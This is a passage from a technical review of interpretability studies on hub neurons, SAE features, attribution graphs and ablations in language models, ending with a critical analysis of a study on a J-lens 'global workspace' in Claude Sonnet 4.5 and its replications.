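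This test partly favors the output score, because both count tokens from the same list. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent. It rates whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instructions. The table shows the combined ratings for a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
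| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no cut-off | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a fine-tuning method | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's original figures. The gain over their own run without a cut-off is smaller, at 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The average covers only the features that passed the cut-off, so the method does not help with a concept whose feature failed it. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt still worked about twice as well.

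The two scores resemble in-degree and out-degree but measure something narrower, since neither counts how many units a feature influences or is influenced by. A feature that affects hundreds of later features without promoting any particular token would have an output score near zero. The middle-layer features that score low on both may therefore include hubs, so it would be a mistake to call them peripheral.

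*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested a different score, which measures how closely a feature's activation is related to the behavior the researcher wants. Across several methods and tasks, steering with only the top-scoring features was also not the best choice. Features whose directions were close to that of the target behavior tended to steer about equally well. The likely reason is that SAEs can split one concept across several features, so a strict cut-off may keep one part and drop the others.

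## High-degree units in language models and what happens when they are removed

If units with high scores matter more than others, removing them should damage the model more. But removing any large group of units may damage it, and units with many edges are often also very active, so the result depends on which other units the researchers remove for comparison.

### Hubs among correlated neurons

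*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* tests this on graphs of correlated activity. The units, which the paper calls neurons, are the individual numbers in the residual stream at one layer. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 896 per layer, and the 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120. The edges are correlations between neurons over a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens. Because correlation has no direction, each neuron has a single degree and the graph has no sources or sinks.

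The researchers averaged the graphs over many texts and picked the 50 neurons with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were also hubs in the graph of every individual text.

They then set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero at every token and tested five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Removing either the most active neurons or those with the highest degree lowered it by at least 20%, and the drop was larger for the high-degree neurons in every model.

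| Model size (parameters) | Drop in accuracy after removing hubs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 45.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 57.5% |
| 3 billion | 61.6% |
| 7 billion | 66.6% |
| 14 billion | 69.8% |

The drops appear to be relative to each model's normal accuracy. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. If every model fell to that level, the five would have started at about 46%, 59%, 65%, 75% and 83%, which are plausible scores for models of these sizes. Larger models may therefore have lost more only because they started with higher accuracy. For the largest model, the paper reports a 95.5% advantage for degree over activation, which probably means that removing the most active neurons lowered accuracy by about 36%.

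This is a large effect from very few neurons, about nine in the smallest model. But the hubs' high degree and their importance may both have a simpler cause, the enormous values that language models produce in a few dimensions at a few token positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies these values. Models use them to create attention sinks, which are positions that attract attention whatever their content (unrelated to sinks in a graph). As a result, most of the variance in a middle layer can lie along a single direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the five models in the hub experiment, that direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance.

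A shared direction like this creates correlations between neurons even if their functions are unrelated. If 90% of the variance of each of two neurons comes from the shared direction and the rest is independent, their correlation is 0.9 or −0.9. The hubs could then be the neurons that follow this direction most closely, which would also explain why they are the same on every text. Removing them could disturb the attention sinks, while removing nine random neurons would usually miss the few dimensions with enormous values. This can't be the whole explanation, because ranking by activation should also find those dimensions, and removing the neurons it ranked highest did less damage. But the experiment has no comparison group that matches the hubs in activation or in the share of variance along the shared direction.

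The researchers also zeroed the lowest-degree neurons in a middle layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zeroing 10% of the layer's neurons lowered accuracy by 2.86%, and zeroing 25% lowered it by 11.73%. Accuracy stayed above 51% after the larger cut, compared with 30% for WANDA, a pruning method based on activations. The paper doesn't report the effect of removing a random 10% or 25%, so these results don't show that low-degree neurons matter less than average ones.

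The correlation graphs contain a lot of information. In the smallest Qwen model, a small network trained on the full matrix of correlations explained 91% of the variation in how well the model predicted different texts, compared with 40% for one trained on activations. However, the matrix has about 800,000 entries, while the activation baseline had only 896 numbers. The comparison is also weak evidence about degree, which reduces each row of the matrix to a single number.

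### The same test in vision-language models

*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models*, which shares an author with the earlier paper, repeated the removal test on models that answer questions about images. It defines a neuron's degree as the sum of the absolute values of its correlations, which this report calls strength. For each image and question, the researchers zeroed the top 1% of neurons by degree, the top 1% by activation or a random 1%. Removing high-degree neurons again lowered accuracy the most, on two datasets and in two models.

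The published comparison covers only layer 11 in InternVL3-1B and layer 0 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The effect was strongest in these layers, so removing hubs probably does less in a typical layer.

The researchers also scaled a few hubs up or down instead of removing them. Changing just one neuron in InternVL3-1B, or five in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, substantially hurt performance, and amplifying them did about as much harm as suppressing them. This suggests the models need these neurons to stay within a narrow range. But neurons that carry a large constant signal would behave the same way, and the researchers didn't scale any ordinary neurons for comparison.

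In another experiment, they took a strongly correlated pair and replaced one neuron's activation with its partner's. This did little damage. A random replacement did more, and the partner's activation with its sign reversed did the most. The paper concludes that the edge is functionally meaningful. But if two neurons have nearly the same activations, replacing one with the other changes little and reversing the sign changes a lot, even if neither neuron influences the other.

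### GraphGhost: merging many prompts into one graph

Dai, Long and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGhost*, combined attribution graphs from many prompts into one. They trained transcoders for each layer, then traced which earlier tokens contributed to the last token of a model's answer and at which layers. They repeated this for each contributing token that the model had generated, until only tokens from the question remained.

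A node in the merged graph is a token at a layer, such as "the" at layer 20. It combines all features active on that token at that layer, across every occurrence of the token in different texts. Dai and colleagues took the union of the edges from all samples, added up their weights, and normalized each row of the resulting matrix to sum to 1. They applied this to five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets of mathematical, logical and scientific questions. Tracing one sample took half an hour to three hours on an Nvidia H200 chip.

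They used in-degree to find nodes that merge information from many others. To compare layers, they calculated each layer's share of all incoming edges:

R_ℓ = Σ_i d_i(ℓ) / Σ_k Σ_i d_i(k)

where d_i(ℓ) is the in-degree of node i in layer ℓ, and the sum in the denominator covers all layers k. They also ranked nodes by PageRank, but first reversed the edges that lead to the model's outputs. A node can therefore rank high because it receives strong influence from other nodes or because it strongly influences an output, so the score mixes the two directions that a source-hub-sink grouping keeps apart.

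The tokens with the highest in-degree were mostly spaces, periods and "the". Merging occurrences of the same token into one node makes this likely, because each new occurrence of a common token can add edges to that node. A rare token with as many inputs per occurrence will have a much lower in-degree in the merged graph.

Dai and colleagues tested the nodes by muting them, setting the model's values to zero wherever the token occurred at that layer. Muting "the" at layer 20 made a model switch from English to Chinese halfway through an answer. Muting the period at layer 25 changed the model's reasoning on a word problem about crayons and corrected its answer from 19 to 17.

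They then muted the 20 nodes with the highest PageRank one at a time and used another language model to judge whether the answer still meant the same thing. The table shows the average share of answers that changed.

| Model | Nodes ranked 1–10 | Nodes ranked 11–20 | Most influential node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 25% | 84% |

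Higher-ranked nodes had larger effects, though the difference was small for Llama. In all three models, the most influential node was a space in one of the last layers. At that stage, the vector at a position is used mainly to predict the next token, so muting spaces can disrupt the prediction after every space. It's hard to tell how much the node's place in the graph adds to this effect, because the test didn't include random nodes or equally common tokens from the same layer for comparison.

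In-degree did match one effect. When Dai and colleagues muted the period at one layer of Qwen3-0.6B at a time, the model switched languages most often when they muted it at middle layers with a high share of incoming edges. Changes in the answer's meaning became more common as they muted it closer to the upper layers, which they attribute to those layers' more direct connection to the output.

### Feedforward loops

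A motif analysis of 99 attribution graphs counted all 16 possible patterns of connection among three nodes. The graphs covered tasks from arithmetic to creative writing and had between 24 and 433 nodes. The analysis compared each graph with 1,000 random rewirings that preserved its node degrees and layer order.

The feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B, was more common than chance in every graph, including the small ones. On average, its count was 25.7 standard deviations above the mean for the rewired graphs. This score partly reflects graph size, since it had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the number of edges.

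The result shows that the edges among nodes form more loops than the degrees alone would produce. For example, in a graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for saying a capital was the endpoint of five loops. This makes the feature a reasonable candidate for ablation, but the analysis included no ablations. The result also can't show that hubs matter, because the rewired graphs have the same hubs.

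The loops may also arise simply because edges cluster within token positions. Only attention carries influence between positions, so this clustering is likely, and clustered edges form many triangles. Rewirings that ignore position would remove the clustering and make the loops look more surprising than they are.

### Predicting reasoning errors

Degrees could still be useful for prediction even if hubs have no special role. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* tests whether attribution graphs can reveal mistakes in a model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built a graph for each reasoning step. They pruned each graph and gave its statistics to a classifier that predicted whether the step was wrong.

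AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%. On arithmetic, the classifier's AUROC was 92.5%, compared with 76.5% for the best method that didn't use graphs. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it was 70.2%, compared with 62.6%.

The classifier used three families of statistics. The topological family includes average and maximum degree, betweenness (how often a node lies on the shortest paths between others), edge density and path lengths. The second family describes how active and influential the nodes are, and the third contains global statistics such as the number of nodes and the model's uncertainty about the next token. The researchers removed one family at a time and retrained the classifier to see what each contributed on arithmetic. The last column shows the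 share of correct steps that the classifier wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the errors.

| Statistics used | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.5% | 37.1% |
| Without topology | 90.9% | 39.2% |
| Without global statistics | 89.6% | 44.5% |
| Without node activation and influence | 88.3% | 49.1% |

The topology family of statistics helped the least. Degree is only part of that family, so it may add even less to the other statistics. Because the families overlap, degree might predict errors reasonably well by itself, but the paper doesn't report a classifier that uses only degree.

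The patterns also transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic reached only 57.0% on the word problems in GSM8K, below the best method without graphs. A degree pattern that indicates an error in arithmetic may therefore not indicate one in a word problem.

The researchers corrected some mistakes by intervening on single features. When the model multiplied too early in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), they set a feature associated with multiplication to zero, and the model then gave the correct answer, 147. They had found the feature through its unusually high activation, so this result is not evidence that degree helps identify which features to change.

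### What the weights reveal about a feature

All these graphs depend on the text the model is processing. But Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated the roles of SAE features from weights alone, in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They multiplied the vector that activates a feature by the model's token embeddings to find the input tokens that turn it on. They used the logit lens, as Arad and colleagues did, to find the output tokens it promotes.

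A feature counted as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. For example, a feature that promotes "trust", "distrust" and "trusted" would qualify. On the output side, 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B were semantic. In Llama, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last, while features with clear input tokens were common only in early layers.

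These shares depend heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set the cut-off for each of the three measures at its median in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In that layer, 12.5% of the features would pass if the three measures were unrelated, and 50% if they always agreed. When they changed the cut-offs, the pattern across layers was much more stable than the shares. The roughly three-quarters of Gemma's features that failed may still be useful in ways other than promoting a few related tokens.

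One such function is directing attention. For each attention head in the next layer, Liu and Deng calculated how strongly feature i at one position would attend to feature j at another:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

Here q_i and k_j are the vectors that the head computes from the two features, and d is the number of dimensions in each. The softmax function turns each row of scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Liu and Deng call j a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten largest shares of attention it receives average more than 25%.

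A key hub receives attention, but the head moves information from the attended position to the one that attends, so the score resembles an outgoing score more than an incoming one. The score also measures strong influence on ten features rather than influence on many. In the calculation, all features compete for attention at once, which never happens in real text.

To check the scores, Liu and Deng set key hubs to zero in the running model and measured the change in the attention the hubs received. They compared each hub with a non-hub feature that was active at the same position in the same prompt and had an output vector of similar length. In the median pair, removing the hub changed attention 9 to 37 times as much as removing the other feature, depending on the model and layer. The hub had the larger effect in 88% to 98% of pairs. For features that concentrate their own attention on a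 few others, the median ratio was 43 to 2,161.

These are the most carefully matched comparisons among the removal experiments. They may still be biased, because Liu and Deng used the prompts on which the selected features were most active. Matching the length of the output vectors doesn't ensure that the two features were equally active, and a more active feature adds more to the residual stream. Differences in activation are unlikely to explain a ratio in the hundreds, but they could account for part of a ninefold difference.

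The test also measured attention, not the model's performance. It shows that weights can predict which features will influence attention, but a head can attend differently without the answer changing. A comparable test of semantic features had a similar limitation. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing its matched feature did. This directly tests the token prediction, but not the feature's overall importance.

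### Degrees measured by ablation

Researchers can also ablate each feature and count how many later features change. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* did this for the 4,065 features mentioned earlier and suggests, but doesn't test, that the model may be fragile if its roughly 70 largest hubs are removed. A feature with a high degree on this measure changes many later features by definition, but those changes might not affect the final prediction.

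The paper also reports that 8 of the top 20 hubs (40%) had no biological label and presents this as evidence that labeled features are a biased sample. But 46% of all features had no label, so the top hubs were slightly more likely to have a label than the average feature.

Depth also affects these counts. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), the largest hub was in the first layer, and ablating it changed 8,028 features across 17 later layers. Features in layer 16 had in-degrees of 88 to 93 out of a possible 120. The paper describes early hubs as broadcast nodes and says information converges in layer 16, but depth alone could produce the same pattern.

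### Degree compared with activation and frequency

The removal tests used very different comparison groups.

| Study | Units removed | Compared with | Outcome | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* | Top 1% by degree | Top 1% by activation, random 1% | Accuracy | Number of units and layer only |
| *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* | Top 1% by degree | Top 1% by activation, random 1% | Accuracy | Number of units and layer only |
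| Dai and colleagues | Top 10 by PageRank, one at a time | Ranks 11–20 | Changed answers | None |
| Liu and Deng | Key hubs, one at a time | Other features at the same position | Attention | Length of output vector, prompt and position |

In the two correlation studies, removing units with high degree did more damage than removing the most active ones. This is evidence in favor of degree, but it compares only the extremes of two rankings, so it doesn't show whether degree predicts damage among equally active units. None of the four studies compared degree with how often a unit is active, and frequency is an especially likely explanation for the damage from removing nodes in GraphGhost.

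Activation is a demanding baseline, at least for SAE features. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 ablations of single features in Pythia-410M, a small language model. The size of a feature's activation had a rank correlation of 0.896 with how much removing it changed the next-token probabilities. A better prediction used the formula

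½ Δhᵀ G Δh

where Δh is the change that the ablation makes to the model's activations, and G describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in each direction. Its rank correlation was 0.997, which leaves almost nothing for degree to add when the aim is to predict the immediate effect of removing one feature.

The effect of removing a group of units can be much larger or smaller than the sum of the effects of removing each one. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that masking critical neurons one at a time did little, while masking the whole set made performance collapse suddenly. In the single-cell model, removing three features together had only about 59% of the effect expected from adding up their separate effects. The collapse after removing 1% of a layer's neurons therefore doesn't show that each hub is important, and testing hubs one at a time can underestimate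 the importance of the group.

*Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026) simulates biological neurons and has a control that the language-model studies lack. It removed the 7.5% of excitatory neurons with the most connections (the hubs) and compared this with removing the same number of random neurons and, separately, as many random connections as were lost with the hubs. The network normally responded to a stimulus after about 25 milliseconds, and still did after either random removal. Without the hubs, its response was weak and scattered and peaked after about 100 milliseconds. The number of connections lost can't explain that delay, although removing random connections also considerably worsened a measure of signal quality.

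Even a well-matched experiment can mislead if the damage depends on how the SAE was trained. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs several times on the same activations with different random starting points. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Each SAE had rebuilt the one dominant direction from a different set of features, whose other effects canceled out. Removing one feature broke the cancellation and did damage, even if the feature represented nothing the original model used.

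In the models where this problem occurred, removing the dominant direction before training the SAE, then adding it back afterward, raised the share of top features that recurred to 73–99.5%. Delisle and Tan didn't measure degree. But a feature that helps rebuild a direction shared by nearly all activations could easily correlate strongly with many others, and so appear to be both a hub and unusually important.

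## A worked case: which directions in Claude are read and written most widely

Most of the removal experiments started with high-degree units and tested whether they mattered. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic worked in the opposite order. They first found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what the model might say, then measured how widely the rest of the network connects to them.

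A neuron reads a direction if its input weights point along it, and writes the direction if its output weights do. A direction's outgoing score comes from the neurons that read it, and its incoming score comes from the neurons that write it. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.

### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Adding a little of that direction to the residual stream tends to make the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later in the text.

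To find these directions, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t would change the final stream at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. They average the resulting Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. They then multiply J_ℓ by W_U, the matrix that converts the final stream into a score for each token. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token. In practice they stop one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes makes the results noisier.

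Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose a direction raises the score of "lemon" by 0.2 on every prompt, but raises the score of "the" by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Its average effect is 0.2 for "lemon" and 0 for "the". The logit lens, which leaves out J_ℓ, works in late layers but often produces meaningless tokens in earlier ones.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The "spider" vector was strongly active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 prompts. This is good evidence that later layers use these directions to work out the answers.

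About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a position in the middle layers, and together they explain less than 10% of the variance in the activations. This is very different from Qwen2.5-7B, where a single direction dominates and may account for the model's hubs.

### Scoring features by kurtosis

Gurnee and colleagues also tested SAE features, which don't have to correspond to single tokens. To see how closely a feature aligns with J-lens vectors, they multiply its direction by W_U J_ℓ, which gives a score s for every token. If a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest don't, the feature aligns with a small set of J-lens vectors. Excess kurtosis measures this:

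κ = E[(s − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The fourth power gives extreme scores a large weight, and subtracting 3 makes κ zero for a bell curve. If 10 of 10,000 tokens have a score of 12 and the others follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, κ is about 15.

A feature for numerical limits has a κ of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features. Its top tokens include "limit" in several forms and languages, and it is active on phrases such as "strictly positive". A feature for section headers in academic papers has a κ of 0.3, and its top tokens have no clear relation to headers.

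A feature that only promotes the next word can also have a high κ. Gurnee and colleagues count a feature as an output feature if, in the text where it is most active, the next token is among the feature's top ten more than 10% of the time. However, they group features by κ alone in the connectivity tests, so the most aligned group can include output features.

### Early, workspace and output layers

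The researchers divide Claude into early layers, workspace layers and output layers. The term "workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which specialized processes share information through a common channel. The workspace layers are roughly layers 38 to 92.

Gurnee and colleagues found these boundaries by comparing the layers on how similar each token's J-lens vector was to those of other tokens. The layers formed a short late block (the output layers), a long middle block (the workspace) and an early block. Other measures changed at similar depths. In the early layers, the lens output is mostly noise. In the workspace, the lens's top tokens often name a concept that persists across several positions, and in the output layers they increasingly match the next token.

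All these measures use the lens, but an experiment that didn't use it provides evidence that the early boundary isn't simply the depth at which the lens starts to work. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

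### Breadth

The connectivity tests use a weight graph with neurons on one side and directions on the other. The edge between neuron i and direction j is the cosine

C_ij = cos(w_i, v_j)

where w_i contains the neuron's input weights or its output weights, and v_j is the direction. Most of these cosines are noise from superposition, so the breadth test keeps only each neuron's best match.

Gurnee and colleagues took 2,000 features from each of six bands of κ: the top 1%, 1–5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–50% and the bottom half. For each neuron, they found which of the 12,000 features had the highest cosine similarity with its input weights, and assigned the neuron to that feature's band. If alignment with the J-lens made no difference, each band would get about 17% of the neurons.

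In the early workspace layers, up to 42% of the neurons had their best match in the top band, and 6% had it in the bottom band. The other four bands fell between them in order of κ. An average feature in the top band was therefore the best match for about seven times as many neurons as one in the bottom band. The order was the same for output weights, but the differences were largest in the late workspace layers.

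These shares count only the best match for each neuron, so unlike ordinary degrees, they leave out a feature that is the second-best match for every neuron. Each share is also a total for 2,000 features, so the top band's 42% could come from most of its features or from a few dozen with very many matches. The result shows that the band is well connected as a group, but doesn't identify individual hubs.

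The researchers repeated the test without an SAE. They matched each neuron against a pool of half J-lens vectors and half weight vectors from neurons in an adjacent layer. J-lens vectors were the best match for roughly 15% of neurons before the workspace and 60–65% within it, compared with 50% by chance. The early figure is probably low because J-lens vectors in those layers occupy only a small part of the activation space, so they can't align closely with most neurons. The advantage within the workspace is clear, but smaller than the sevenfold gap between the SAE bands.

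### Strength

A second test adds up a direction's strongest connections. Gurnee and colleagues set a threshold τ at the 99.9th percentile of the absolute cosines between neurons and random directions. They then sum the squares of the cosines beyond it:

tail energy of v = Σ_i C_iv², for neurons with |C_iv| > τ

Dividing by the same sum for random directions gives a score of 1 to a typical random direction.

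The threshold removes most of the noise. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, it would cut the noise from about 24 to about 0.3, so the direction with 20 real connections would score about seven times as high as a random one.

In the workspace layers, features with a higher κ had higher scores for both reading and writing. Compared with random directions, J-lens vectors scored well above and the weight vectors of individual neurons scored about the same. As in the breadth test, reading was strongest in the early workspace layers and writing in the late ones.

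Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a companion post for general readers, reports that far more components read and write these patterns than ordinary ones, by a factor of about a hundred in some parts of the network. This factor is much larger than the sevenfold gap in the breadth test, so it may come from tail energy. If so, it need not mean a hundred times as many connections. Tail energy squares the cosines, so 25 times as many connections, each twice as strong, would also give a factor of 100.

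The strength test compares each direction only with neurons in the next layer for reading and in the previous layer for writing, so early directions don't have more possible readers than late ones. The difference in timing is therefore not simply the depth effect that makes early units sources and late units sinks. But the test also leaves out any neuron that reads the direction several layers later.

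Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many parts of the model read these directions as soon as they carry useful information, while writing to them increases as the model prepares its output. The directions therefore resemble sources early in the workspace and sinks late in it, although both their read and write scores are higher than those of random directions. A token also has a different J-lens vector at each layer, so the most widely read and most widely written vectors are different units, even when they belong to the same token.

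### Gain through the MLP layers

The researchers also measured how strongly a whole MLP layer responds to a direction. They fed the direction into the next MLP layer, m, and compared the length of the output with the typical output for random directions:

gain of v = ‖m(v)‖ / median of ‖m(random direction)‖

The gain of J-lens vectors was about 1 before the workspace, rose to roughly 10 within it and fell again in the last layers. The output directions of individual neurons had a gain of about 1 throughout. Among SAE features, the gain was highest in the top κ band and close to 1 in the bottom half.

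In the early workspace layers, the top SAE features had an even higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that some features match the directions the model uses more closely than J-lens vectors do, since each J-lens vector has to represent a single token.

Gain measures the size of the response but not how many neurons produce it, so one very responsive neuron could produce the same gain as hundreds of weaker ones. The test feeds the layer one direction at a time. In normal use, the residual stream contains much other information that can change which neurons respond. The researchers describe their measure as a first approximation.

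### Attention heads that relay these directions

Gurnee and colleagues studied how these directions travel between token positions by examining each attention head's matrix W_OV, which determines how the head transforms the information it moves. They measured the head's gain, which is the average length of W_OV v for these directions v compared with the average for random directions. They also measured whether the head preserves the identity of what it moves.

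To measure how well a head copies J-lens vectors, the researchers pass one vector through the head and rank all the J-lens vectors by how closely they match the output. The head's score for that vector is 1 divided by the original vector's rank, so a rank of third gives 1/3. They average these scores and compare the result with the same measure for random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well gets no credit.

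They ranked the heads in the workspace layers on both measures and gave each head the worse of its two ranks, so a head that ranked 3rd on gain and 40th on preservation would count as 40th. They call the best 1% broadcast heads.

They repeated the selection for other sets of directions, so each set had its own best heads. The heads for J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those for any comparison set. One comparison set was the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which keeps the angles between them but changes how they line up with the model's weights. The vectors' arrangement relative to one another therefore can't explain the result.

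The researchers then set the outputs of the broadcast heads to zero and, as a control, did the same to equally large sets of random heads from the same layers. One test measured whether the model could report a concept they had inserted. They told the model that they might have implanted a thought, added a J-lens vector such as the one for "lightning" while it read the user's message, and asked what it had detected.

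| Measure | No ablation | Without broadcast heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original top 25 J-lens tokens still in the top 25, most affected layers | 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting the inserted concept | 0.54 | 0.09 | slightly above 0.54 |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the broadcast heads act on the contents of the J-lens readout rather than directly on the output. The first two rows are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Removing broadcast heads displaced 33% of the readout's top tokens, about 2.4 times as many as removing random heads did, and changed 2.5 times as many next-token predictions. Relative to this control, it therefore damaged the readout and the output almost equally.

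The third row shows a much more selective effect. Removing the broadcast heads nearly eliminated the model's ability to report the inserted concept, but removing random heads did not. However, the random heads weren't chosen to match the broadcast heads in how strongly they normally act, so part of the difference may come from removing heads that are more active.

### From speech to connectivity

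Gurnee and colleagues defined their group of directions by its link to speech, then measured its connections. They found that these directions tend to be well connected. A researcher who starts from degrees would need evidence of the converse, that well-connected directions tend to be linked to speech.

A small group of features can be much more likely than others to have a high degree and still make up little of the high-degree group. Suppose the most aligned features make up 1% of a dictionary of 100,000 features, and 10% of them pass some threshold for a high degree, compared with 1% of all other features. Then 100 aligned features and 990 others would pass, so the aligned features would make up only about 9% of the high-degree group, despite being ten times as likely to be in it.

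The published tests compare bands of features that the researchers had already sorted by κ. They don't rank the whole dictionary by how widely neurons read and write each feature and then check what the top features have in common. The study therefore doesn't show that degree alone would have found these directions. Some widely connected features might handle punctuation or formatting, for instance.

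### The selection objection

Anthropic published three invited reviews with the paper as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that the J-lens is likely to select influential directions, since it picks out directions that affect later tokens. Its vectors could then be unusually well connected even if they had little else in common.

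The mathematics supports this objection for the outgoing scores. Suppose g is a token's J-lens vector at one layer. One layer earlier, if we leave out attention and rescaling and assume ordinary neurons without gates, its J-lens vector is approximately

v = g + Σ_i s_i (u_i · g) r_i

Here r_i and u_i are the input and output weights of neuron i in the MLP layer between them, and s_i is the average slope of its activation function. The vector v therefore contains the input weights of every neuron that affects the token. For example, suppose only one neuron affects the token, r and g are perpendicular vectors of length 1, s is 1 and u · g is 0.5. Then v has a cosine of 0.5/√1.25, or 0.45, with r, even though g has a cosine of 0 with r.

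Some of the alignment on the read side therefore follows from how the lens is built. This also makes the tenfold gain less surprising, because a direction that strongly affects the next MLP layer usually has more influence on the output. The same concern applies to attention, since the lens counts effects on later positions and only attention heads can carry information between positions.

The results for SAE features are somewhat less vulnerable because an SAE learns its features without using the lens. Also, κ measures how sharply the token scores are peaked, so doubling all of a feature's scores leaves κ unchanged. But a high κ still means that the feature aligns with a few J-lens vectors, which contain the input weights of later neurons.

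The write-side results are the best answer to the objection. The formula for v includes only neurons after the direction, so it doesn't force earlier neurons to write along v. Yet they do so more than chance predicts, and more for features with a higher κ. Training may encourage this, because it adjusts a neuron's output weights according to how the residual stream affects later predictions. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote another of the reviews, suggests that many training updates could lead different parts of a model to use the same direction for a concept. The connections would then be a product of training rather than an artifact of the lens.

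The write-side results are strongest in the last layers of the workspace but more convincing in its early and middle layers. Near the end of the model, J-lens vectors become nearly the same as the directions that directly produce tokens, so neurons that write along them may simply be determining the next token.

None of the controls fully separates a direction's link to speech from its general influence. The rotated vectors test for the effects of geometry, but rotation also removes the original vectors' influence on later layers. A better control would use directions that affect later layers just as strongly but have no link to a small set of tokens. If neurons read and wrote these directions just as widely, general influence would explain the result without any special role for speech.

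Butlin and colleagues also question whether the directions form one system. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with separate mechanisms for each. So J-lens vectors may be a role group without being a community, since they have similar scores but don't necessarily share readers and writers.

The broadcast heads are the most direct evidence of a shared mechanism, but Butlin and colleagues find this evidence inconclusive because the scores are averages. Three heads that each relay a different third of the vocabulary could have the same average scores as three heads that each relay all of it imperfectly. The reviewers still consider the central finding significant, and say that nobody could have predicted all the effects of J-lens vectors from how the lens works.

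### Directions over shared neurons

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory behind the term "workspace", wrote the remaining review. They also published it separately as *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). They emphasize that J-lens vectors are directions over ordinary neurons, which also carry other information, whereas their theory predicts that the brain has specialized neurons with long-range connections.

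A researcher who scored only Claude's neurons could miss these directions entirely, because the output directions of individual neurons had ordinary gain and tail energy. Setting a neuron to zero would also disturb everything else it helps represent, while removing the activation's component along a J-lens vector leaves the perpendicular components unchanged.

The same neuron can contribute to the incoming scores of several directions and the outgoing scores of others. The fact that a neuron connects to many J-lens vectors is therefore not evidence that it belongs to a separate part of the network.

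### Replications

Nanda and two junior researchers tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model with public weights. They built the lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000, and Anthropic's comparisons suggest that 25 is enough. Qwen's layers also formed blocks, but less cleanly, with two or three overlapping bands instead of the one long workspace found in Claude.

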